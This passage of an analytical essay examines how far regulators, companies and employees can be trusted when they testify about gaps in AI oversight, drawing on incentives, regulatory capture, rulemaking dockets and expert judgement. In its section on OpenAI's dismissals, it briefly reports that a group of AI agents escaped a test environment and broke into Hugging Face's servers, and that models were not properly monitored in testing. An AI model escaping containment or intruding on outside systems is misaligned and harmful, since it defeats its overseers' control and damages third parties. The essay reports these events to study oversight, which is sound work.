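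Suppose that 50 of 100 regulators have a shortage. Forty of them report it, and 30 of the other 50 report a shortage that doesn't exist. Of the 70 that complain, 40 are right, so a complaint raises the probability of a shortage from 50% to only 57%. Of the 30 that say they have enough capacity, 10 have a shortage, so a report of adequacy lowers the probability to 33%, a change more than twice as large.

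A regulator's report that its capacity is adequate is stronger evidence than a report of a shortfall, because it goes against the regulator's interest. A regulator seeking more money has good reason to complain of gaps, so it will usually hold back only if it has few to complain of. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements that the speaker had strong reasons not to make.

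Regulators have an incentive to overstate staff shortages in a funding bid but to hide them at an accountability hearing. Suppose that 50 of 100 regulators at such hearings have a shortage, and that only 40% of them admit it, for fear of looking incompetent. Suppose also that 10% of the other 50 claim a shortage, perhaps to protect themselves from later blame. Then 20 of the 25 complaints are true. A complaint raises the probability of a shortage from 50% to 80%, and a report of adequate staffing lowers it only to 40%. The statement "we lack the staff to oversee AI" is therefore much stronger evidence at a hearing than in a funding bid.

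It is often unclear whether a statement serves the speaker's interest. When Andrew Breeze told the February committee that Ofcom had the resources to cope, he spoke against Ofcom's interest if agencies mainly want money, but in line with it if they mainly want a reputation for competence. The number he gave for Ofcom's in-house experts is more useful than his reassurance because the committee can check it.

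Governments have rated their own readiness for health emergencies, and outside experts have rated it too. Comparing the two sets of ratings is a better way than any theory to test whether officials tend to overstate or understate their capacity. When an official admits a shortage against their own interest, that is evidence of sincerity, but the official may still be wrong about how large the shortage is.

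### What companies stand to gain

Industry sometimes reports gaps in oversight, even though companies might be expected to prefer weak regulators, which find fewer violations and impose fewer costs, and so to say that oversight is adequate. In spring 2024, after 12 British regulators published plans for AI at the government's request, the trade association techUK asked for more funding for regulators. It wrote that the plans of the EHRC and of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) showed "a desperate need for additional resources". The MHRA had about three full-time staff working on AI in medical devices and expected to have 7.5 within a year, a number techUK thought very unlikely to meet demand. techUK added that the government's £10 million fund for regulators' AI skills would help with separate projects but did not raise regulators' overall funding.

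techUK's members had two good reasons to want this, even though it looks like a statement against interest. A company that sells AI for diagnosing disease must meet medical device rules, and a regulator with three people for the job can delay its products. techUK also prefers the British approach, in which existing regulators apply existing laws, to the EU's AI Act, which it called prescriptive. If the existing regulators visibly fail, Parliament is more likely to pass something like the EU's law.

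techUK criticised the resources of only some regulators. It thought that Ofcom, the FCA, the ICO and the competition regulator had the resources and expertise their plans required. Selective criticism is more credible than a general complaint, but techUK was judging the regulators by their own plans, so its agreement that the EHRC was short of staff adds little to the EHRC's own statement.

A company may also want strict rules if they hurt its competitors more than they hurt the company itself. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for a yearly safety audit that costs £2 million. A company with sales of £2 billion would spend 0.1% of its sales on the audit, while a start-up with sales of £10 million would spend 20%. The large company could gain from the law despite paying for its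 own audit, and would then have a reason to describe the existing oversight gap as alarming.

Suspicion of self-interest makes it hard for an AI company to give a warning that everyone believes. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive of an "alarmist approach" to AI ahead of the company's sale of shares to the public. A warning about one's own product normally counts as a statement against interest, since it may frighten customers and investors. But a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and it may build support for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The rules a company proposes are more informative than its warning. Asking for obligations that would fall mainly on its own models is better evidence of sincerity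 than asking for fixed costs for everyone.

Companies can also use regulators' weakness to argue for self-regulation, saying that if officials do not understand AI, the government should leave safety standards to the engineers who do. An agency that wants a larger budget and a company that wants the agency to stay away can therefore both say that regulators lack the expertise to oversee AI. Because each has its own reason to make this claim, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents would usually be.

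Vendors that sell AI to banks want the banks to think it is safe, which may be one reason vendors in the Cambridge survey worried less than regulators about cyber resilience. Vendors that sell supervisory technology (suptech), by contrast, benefit when regulators believe they lack tools. Digital Transformation Solutions, which co-published the suptech survey, has a similar interest because it has a catalogue of such tools. Supervisors answered the survey themselves, but a publisher can influence which shortages a survey asks about.

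### What employees may fear to say

Employees of AI companies can see things that no regulator sees, but many own shares or options in their employer. A public report that the company cannot control its models might lower the value of those holdings, so these employees have a financial reason to reassure people or keep quiet. This makes a warning from one of them more believable.

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit documents threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would change the documents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign. Fortune (2024) quoted him describing a "chilling effect" on attempts inside OpenAI to publish research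 on the risks of highly capable AI, and the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over what was appropriate to publish.

Former employees can speak more freely. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The speaker of New York's city council, who had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, then invited him to a hearing on proposed AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A council member weighing such testimony would want to know whether the witness still owned shares in the company and whether an exit agreement limited what they could say.

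OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, the most prominent recent case bearing on what current staff may fear to say. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed programmes on the safety team.

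OpenAI's inquiry began after a September news article described the design of its new model, Astra, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. The design reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on the messaging app Signal. The company suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside OpenAI.

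OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

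In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies published on 8 October, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of the Astra article and say they believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond their job mandates. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that Balesni checked with managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They also write that Wang still had access to an executive's email, granted for recruiting, because IT had not acted on a request to remove it, and that Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Korbak said separately that OpenAI gave the reason for the dismissal only verbally, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR.

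Both accounts serve the interests of the people who gave them. OpenAI would not want to admit that it had dismissed people for raising safety concerns, and the researchers would not want future employers to think that they leaked secrets. An independent investigator could check records of some of the claimed events, such as Wang's request to the IT department and Balesni's exchanges with managers. Disappearing messages are harder to check, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, says that OpenAI reportedly found the setting for them switched on in the researchers' chats with Greenblatt.

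The dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking whichever account is true. If the researchers are right, their former colleagues have good reason to be afraid. Even if OpenAI is right and staff who follow the rules are safe, the company did not say which conduct broke the rules, so employees cannot be sure what they are allowed to tell an outside evaluator.

The evidence that staff actually are afraid is weaker and comes mainly from the three researchers, who no longer work there. Their letter also says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so many staff were willing to take a collective position on AI development before the dismissals. But signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is safer than speaking alone, and much of the most useful testimony about oversight would have to come from the few people who saw a particular failure.

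If employees are afraid to speak publicly, a committee that hears no complaints from them learns almost nothing about whether their company has a serious safety problem. Suppose an employee who knows of such a problem speaks publicly 10% of the time, and one who knows of none claims a problem 1% of the time. If the probability of a problem starts at 50%, a public warning raises it to 91%, while silence lowers it only to 48%. Dismissed employees may have grievances, so 91% is too high for their warnings. If they claimed a nonexistent problem 5% of the time, the figure would be 67%.

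Problems that employees report to their managers may also never reach a regulator or legislator. On 29 October, as Constantin reports, 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Citing the New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and that executives had replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from one of them, Greg Casar, did not mention the warnings.

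## How industry influence can shape what regulators believe

A member of Congress who relied only on OpenAI's August letter could have believed in good faith that nobody had warned the company's executives about poor monitoring. If the New York Times report is right, that belief was false, and a lawmaker who repeated it at a hearing would have unknowingly passed on the company's version.

Industry influence on what officials believe can make the third premise of the argument from testimony, untainted belief, false even when every witness is honest. An official who exaggerates a shortage to win a bigger budget knows roughly how large it is and might admit the true size in a confidential survey. But an official who has absorbed the industry's view would give the same answer there as at a public hearing.

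According to *Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions*, American regulators used to hold their hearings behind closed doors, invite tobacco industry representatives to testify, and consider them scientifically objective. An official who doubted the dangers of workplace smoke at that time could have been sincere. Regulators no longer believe that industry scientists are objective, so such beliefs can change.

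Green Building Advisor's *The Takeover of the EPA* quotes David Moss and Daniel Carpenter, who define regulatory capture as a shift in an agency's actions away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, caused by the industry's "intent and action". This definition covers what an agency does, but the value of its officials' testimony depends on what they believe. An official may take a bribe and still understand the facts, or may hold a belief that came from industry but has never affected a rule.

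### Material, cultural and information capture

Material capture works through rewards such as money, jobs and political support. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, concluding that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). A favourable rule is worth a great deal to each company in an industry and costs each consumer very little, so only the companies organise. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start up since its creation in 1938.

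The AI industry also hires people from government. Two experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, O lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. O had already left office, so this is not a case of a serving official changing sides, but serving officials can see from it what kind of job might be waiting for them. Such rewards mainly threaten officials' sincerity, though people who are paid to hold a view often come to believe it.

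Cultural capture can lead regulators to share an industry's views without any reward for doing so. The legal scholar James Kwak described it in 2013 to explain why American financial regulators trusted the banks before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people whose status they respect, and people they know socially. A supervisor who had studied the same economics as the bankers, admired their skill and met them at the same events could come to share their confidence that large banks managed their own risks well.

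The supply of specialists makes industry likely to influence what AI regulators believe. *Both eyes open* (2023) points out that the people qualified to regulate an industry often have the same qualifications and contacts as the people in it, which can lead to group-think about the risks. However, none of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance. Status did come up in seven of the 17 interviews. One interviewee described executives dismissing outside experts as out of date and promoting "the builders", who supposedly know from experience that there is nothing to fear.

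Information capture affects the evidence that officials see. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner introduced the term in 2010 for the advantage that companies gain from the volume and complexity of the information they send to regulators. An American agency that proposes a rule must invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) explains that the data and studies commenters put into the public record can later serve as a basis for challenging the agency's decision in court. The agency therefore has a strong reason to read everything, and commenters have little reason to be brief. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests submitted massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. Groups with one part-time analyst can't keep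 up with the volume and drop out.

*Vinyl Chloride* reports that manufacturers produce much of the data, often unpublished, that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses to assess the risks of widespread and toxic chemicals. In 2002 the agency's science adviser, Paul Gilman, complained that working with outside parties on these assessments took staff at least as much time as doing the reviews in-house. An EPA toxicologist who relies on manufacturers' data may reason without error and still reach the industry's conclusion, because the industry supplied most of the premises.

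Companies can also influence what regulators believe by supplying too little information. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies publicise hand-picked examples of responsible use. Regulators who depend on companies for access to models are especially vulnerable to this.

### Why agreement with industry does not prove capture

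In 2013 Carpenter, whose theory of agency reputation predicts that regulators will hide their weaknesses, set a demanding standard for proving regulatory capture. Anyone who alleges it must say what the public interest required, in a form others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

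Few allegations meet this standard. *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters, 2019) describes a case that falls short. After Donald Trump succeeded Barack Obama as president, a group of electric utilities and industry associations petitioned the EPA to revisit parts of the Obama administration's rule on coal ash, the toxic waste of coal power stations. Four months later the EPA agreed to reconsider the rule. This sequence is not enough to show capture, though it looks like it. The new administration had promised to cut regulation and might have reopened the rule without a petition, and critics would still have to show how strict a rule the public interest required.

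Rules can often match what the industry wants even when capture played no part. Suppose 20 of 100 rules result from capture, and all 20 match what the industry wanted. If 40 of the other 80 also match, because the cheapest rule was also the sensible one or because companies asked only for what they expected to get, then capture explains only a third of the matching rules. A company's opposition to a rule doesn't prove that the regulator was independent either, since the company may have already weakened the rule through lobbying.

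Researchers differ in how strictly they use the word "capture". In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms around AI, many of them attempts to influence how people talk and think about the technology. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. Wei and colleagues count something as capture only if industry influence produced an outcome against the public interest, and they warn against declaring that American AI policy has already been captured. Attempts to persuade are evidence for the part of Carpenter's test that concerns the industry's actions, but they do not show that anyone changed their mind.

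What regulators say about themselves also calls for caution. When an agency and the companies it regulates both consider existing law adequate for AI, the companies may have persuaded the agency, or both may have read the law correctly.

### What experts say about influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each, because most information about industry influence is not public. They found interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and personal referrals, and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Of the 17 interviews, two were with congressional staffers (one current, one former), five with academics or researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups or funders, and four with European and British think tanks. The paper does not describe any of them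 as working for a regulator.

The interviewer showed them a table of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews naming it (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research and supplying computing power |
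| Information management | 9 | Withholding some information and promoting the rest |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical or social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, joint events, friendly relations |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more than they can assess |

Most of these channels could change what an official sincerely believes. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Others described companies telling lawmakers that regulation would cost the United States its race with China. Most interviewees feared that influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured.

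Using these interviews to judge whether industry has shaped the beliefs of experts and officials is somewhat circular, because the interviewees are experts who move in the same circles. Interviewees named academic capture in ten of the interviews, yet researchers and think-tank staff make up most of the sample. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. If such ties distort judgement, they may have distorted some of the interviewees' answers too. The interviews could also overstate industry influence, because advocacy groups compete with companies for lawmakers' attention and benefit when people think companies have too much of it.

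This evidence is only partly circular, because an interviewee can accurately report a dinner or a grant without being able to judge its effect. Records support some of the reports about access. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. This is evidence of access, but the claim that the meetings changed officials' beliefs still rests on the interviewees' opinion.

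In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed transcripts of six public hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI has tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies' success with it serves American values.

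In some cases the senators sounded surer than the companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the first hearing that the company hoped to build tools that could one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems could not do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Blumenthal also said that a pause in AI development, which some experts had called for, was not going to happen, and a senator who believes that has little reason to ask whether regulators could enforce one.

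The transcripts do not show that the companies planted these ideas. Leach pairs a remark by NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally, that the AI genie was already out of the bottle with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the phrase from Dally's testimony. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a university professor who had signed the call for a pause. Senators and executives may have drawn on the same news coverage, and some of what they agreed on may be true.

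### What companies put on the public record

Comments on proposed rules offer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 American federal dockets on AI, which are the public files for proposed rules or requests for information. All 40 had led to some government response, such as a guidance document or a report. The researchers removed comments under two pages, duplicates and mass-mailed letters, which left 2,664 comments. Businesses had sent 709 of these, more than any other group. The researchers used a language model to find every source the comments cited, and checked its output against a sample labelled by hand.

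Business comments contained less technical material than others, the opposite of what we would expect if companies used comments to overwhelm agencies with it. At equal length, comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses, those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and those from government bodies 2.2 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses did.

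Companies did not stand out for citing their own work either. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and nine universities. However, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

These results count against the idea that AI companies are overwhelming American agencies with cited literature. This fits the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. The results are weaker evidence against information capture in general, partly because Wagner's theory is about volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes differences in volume. The researchers estimate that doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a company could match a university's number of citations by writing twice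 as much.

Citation counts also leave out evidence that only a company has. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results may cite nothing, so its comment would score zero even if the agency relied on it heavily. The researchers also counted trade associations separately from businesses, although the associations often represent the same companies. The associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses and more than three times as many legal sources. The researchers suggest a division of labour, in which firms write informally and their associations supply the legal support. Combining the two groups would narrow the citation gap between industry and everyone else.

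Much influence never appears in a docket. Holm and Goodwin cite research that found extensive influence by organised interests both before and during the comment stage. A private meeting where an official first hears how to think about a problem produces no comment to count. A docket also doesn't show who paid for research. If a university cites a study that an AI company funded, the citation counts as the university's evidence. Some rules have no comment stage. Minovi and Choiniere (2025) found in *Access Denied* that six American science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of the second Trump administration and skipped public comment for 182 of them.

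### What regulators do with comments

Whether evidence in comments can shape officials' beliefs depends on how officials treat it, and two studies cited by Tran and colleagues seem to conflict on this point. Topazian, McGinty and Hearne (2024) surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

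Both findings can be true. If an agency cites 90 comments but changes the rule in response to only 30, all of which contain good data, its staff could truthfully say that they value data, even though two-thirds of the cited comments had no effect on the text. Officials may also value a comment that confirms their draft, which gives them no reason to change it. The studies also differ in scope, since Love looked at rules from across the federal government and the survey covered only one agency's former staff.

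Other evidence supports the view that agencies answer some comments for legal reasons. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports that on economically significant rules, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and less often when it asked for a change of substance. Comments on a rule's legal basis received the most detailed replies but rarely changed policy, so a long reply is a poor sign of influence. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, uses citations in final rules to measure how responsive the US financial markets regulator is to members of Congress. If Love's pattern holds there, many of those citations are only acknowledgements.

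Estimates of how much rules change also depend on the unit counted. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey counted clause by clause and found that agencies drop or alter most of the individual duties they first propose. This count does not show who caused the changes.

The survey of former EPA staff is also insider testimony. Regulators like to think they follow the evidence, and few would say that they valued comments from companies with good lawyers. Even if their answer is accurate, it does not show that they resist industry influence. Information capture works on conscientious officials because, when they give weight to data, they also give weight to whoever can afford to produce it.

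### Would private regulators be harder to capture?

Some writers conclude from the risk of capture that governments should not regulate AI directly. Dickinson argues for relying on general law, such as fraud and negligence law, because the largest technology companies are likely to shape any rules written specially for them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to oversee AI developers who opt in. In return, those developers would be protected from some lawsuits. Ball argues that capture can grow out of routine contact, without any corruption, especially in technical fields where regulators find it hard not to defer to companies' expertise. A single regulator also gives every other interest group, from lawyers to media companies, one place to apply pressure.

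Companies can capture private regulators too. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports a system of private regulators but concedes that they would sell their services to AI companies and might help those companies cheat on the government's goals. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before 2008 because the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings. Wei and colleagues' interviewees already worried that AI auditors depend on the companies they assess and attend the same events as people from those companies.

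*Both eyes open* argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would resist capture better than a single public one, but it does not model capture or claim to have solved it. Competition would help most if the government could compare the regulators' verdicts. If two private regulators inspected the same developer and reached different verdicts, officials would have a reason to look more closely. But if developers choose their regulators and prefer lenient ones, the verdicts will tend to agree because they are all lenient.

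### Complacency or dependence

Capture could distort a judgement of oversight capacity in two directions. One official may come to believe that AI needs little oversight because companies manage the risks well, and so report a small gap. Another may come to believe that only companies understand AI, and so underrate what the agency can do.

In its second year, the invented agency that audits hiring systems had a gap of 560 audits. An official who accepts the industry's view that an audit every two years is enough will report a gap of 160. An official who thinks all 800 systems need a yearly audit, but that inspectors understood the software in only 100 of their 240 audits, will report 700. Someone who accepts both the two-year schedule and the count of 100 will report 300, which is closer to the truth than 160 only because one error partly offsets the other.

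Nobody appears to have measured which error is more common among AI regulators, but the interviews give some reason to expect both. Agenda-setting, which came up in nearly every interview, mostly encourages officials to think that less regulation is needed. Deference to "the builders" encourages them to doubt their own competence. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel warns that regulators who cannot match private salaries may come to rely on companies as the only judges of technical questions. An official can hold both beliefs, since someone who thinks that only the companies understand AI has reason to accept their assurance that it is safe.

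The direction of the bias would then depend on the question. Such an official would report a severe shortage of skills, as 68% of the regulators in the Cambridge survey did when they cited limited expertise or resources, but might see little cause for concern when asked about risk. Most of the reported shortage is probably real, because agencies do struggle to hire specialists. The remedy an official proposes can help show how far industry has shaped their view. A regulator who says the agency lacks expertise and asks for its own engineers does not seem to have accepted that only industry can judge AI, whereas one who concludes that companies should write the safety tests may have learned both the problem and the solution from them.

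## What honest insiders cannot see

Officials who answer questions about AI oversight frankly, and whose beliefs don't come from industry, may still have no way to observe what they are asked about. Their colleagues may be unable to observe it either.

### Violations that leave no record

A regulator's *detection rate* is the share of all violations that it finds. It can't calculate this rate from its own records, because a violation that nobody noticed leaves no case file, no fine and often no complaint. A weak regulator's records can therefore look much like those of a strong regulator whose companies behave well.

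Tax authorities have the same problem, because a successful evader looks the same as an honest taxpayer in audit data. An examiner who misses most evasion sees mostly people who appear honest, and could sincerely testify that evasion is rare. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein 1991) used American audit data from 1982 and 1985 to estimate evasion and detection together. The results suggested that the average examiner found about half of the evaded income, though Feinstein urged caution because it is hard to tell taxpayers who evade little from examiners who miss a lot. Examiners also differed widely, and these differences affected the amount of evasion found at least as much as differences between taxpayers did.

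Insiders can't judge oversight capacity from the number of violations found alone. In the model from Buechel and Muehlheusser's *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (2014), people break a rule when their gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose that 100 companies could gain from breaking an AI rule, that their gains are spread evenly between nothing and £100,000, and that the fine is £100,000.

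| | Lax regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 20% | 80% |
| Expected fine | £20,000 | £80,000 |
| Companies that break the rule | 80 | 20 |
| Companies caught | 16 | 16 |

An agency head who tells a committee about 16 cases could be running either agency.

Sparrow (2010), in *Invisible harms*, explains that some harms are hard to find because offenders hide them, and others because victims are reluctant to report them. With AI, victims may not know they were harmed. A job applicant rejected by biased software may receive the same email as every other rejected applicant, so a regulator that relies on complaints would hear little about the bias.

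### Systems that never leave the company

Regulators can learn about an AI product on the market from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. They have none of these sources for a system that a company uses only in-house, for example to write code or speed up its own AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined how four sets of rules treated such systems as of January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, state laws in California and New York, and a bill in the US Congress.

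A regulator normally has to establish that the law covers an activity before it can demand information, assess compliance and enforce the rules. To establish this for an in-house AI system, it needs to know, for example, how much computing power went into training the system, what the system can do and whether staff are using it. But it has no power to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies.

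The clearest case is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request, but officials would have to know whom to ask. It would also ban the release of systems that don't comply, but the ban wouldn't affect systems that stay inside the company.

New York's law requires large developers to register and to renew every two years, which tells officials which companies to ask but not which systems to ask about. New York and California also require quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Regulators don't receive the underlying test results, and neither law gives them a way to verify the summaries.

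This circularity is weaker in practice than on paper. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and officials could name most of them from the news. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. California also protects some employees who report concerns. Kwon and Casper argue that officials learn about failures through these channels but not about normal operations, so they have no baseline for recognising anything unusual. American nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

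An AI regulator can reliably describe what the law lets it demand and what companies have sent it, but not what happens inside the companies. It could truthfully say it had seen no violations even if it had no way to look for them.

### What company staff cannot see

An engineer at an AI company may know which safety checks colleagues skipped last month, but not how many other companies the regulator investigated or which complaints it dropped. Regulators keep much of this confidential. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions*, American examiners disclose a bank's rating directly only to its senior managers and to supervisory staff. Most of the bank's employees never see the rating, and its managers don't see other banks' ratings.

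Suppose a regulator inspects 100 of 2,000 companies each year, choosing those that look riskiest. Managers at the other 1,900 never meet an inspector and may conclude that nobody enforces the law. Managers at the 100 may conclude that enforcement is strict. A survey of all 2,000 would mostly record the view that nobody enforces the law, whether the inspectors had found nearly every serious violation or hardly any.

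Companies may still have some sense of how often the regulator detects violations. A company that has broken a rule for years without consequence knows of one undetected violation. Buechel and Muehlheusser assume that potential offenders judge their chances of getting caught fairly well, but this is more plausible for parking than for AI, where companies have few past cases to learn from.

### When experience makes a judgement trustworthy

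Experienced people can sometimes judge well what they cannot measure. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied good decisions by people such as fire commanders, largely agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

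Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect infections before blood tests did. Stock pickers fail the first, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease.

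An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because it depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, and weak evidence can fit together very well.

Bank examiners come close to meeting both conditions. *Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States has more than 7,000 examiners, who cover over 2,500 bank holding companies a year. Banks keep similar accounts, and some later fail, so examiners can learn something about their earlier judgements. Gaul and Jones (2021) found that examiners' ratings between 1984 and 2020 predicted banks' later performance and risk.

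Even so, examiners disagree. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that when federal and state examiners took turns inspecting the same American banks, the federal examiners downgraded them about twice as often. At least one group was therefore consistently too strict or too lenient. Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that 20–30% of the variation in ratings was unexplained but not just noise, and they note that two examiners with identical private information could in principle give different ratings.

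Aviation inspectors probably meet the conditions for reliable judgment in part of their work. Aircraft of one model share the same parts, and manuals set limits on wear. An inspector sees many similar parts, and a mechanic who removes one can show whether the inspector was right. Judging whether an airline is well managed is harder. Major accidents are rare, so an inspector who wrongly trusts an airline may never find out.

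Kahneman and Klein think it is the rule among professionals to be skilled at some parts of their job but not others, which they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting fraud.

AI regulators are in the worst position. The systems they judge change quickly, and Kwon and Casper describe how a model assessed in January could be substantially different by March after daily adjustments. Regulators handle few cases, and each takes a long time. An official who wrongly clears a system may never learn of the mistake. Feedback can also mislead, because an agency that audits only companies that look careless will find violations there and may conclude that it knows where to look.

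Insiders are more likely to develop good judgment on narrower tasks. An inspector who runs the same statistical test on ten hiring systems a year, and later sees whom the employers hired, could become good at spotting unfair ones. That skill would not transfer to estimating how many unfair systems the agency misses. Legislators need that estimate to judge the oversight gap, but nobody at the agency gets feedback on its accuracy.

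### Whether weak performers know they are weak

If the least capable regulators also overrated themselves most, their assurances that they were capable would be very weak evidence. The usual evidence for this pattern is *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. Across four studies, people took tests of humour, grammar or logic and estimated how well they had done. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning attributed this partly to the fact that the skills needed to get an answer right are often also needed to recognise a wrong one.

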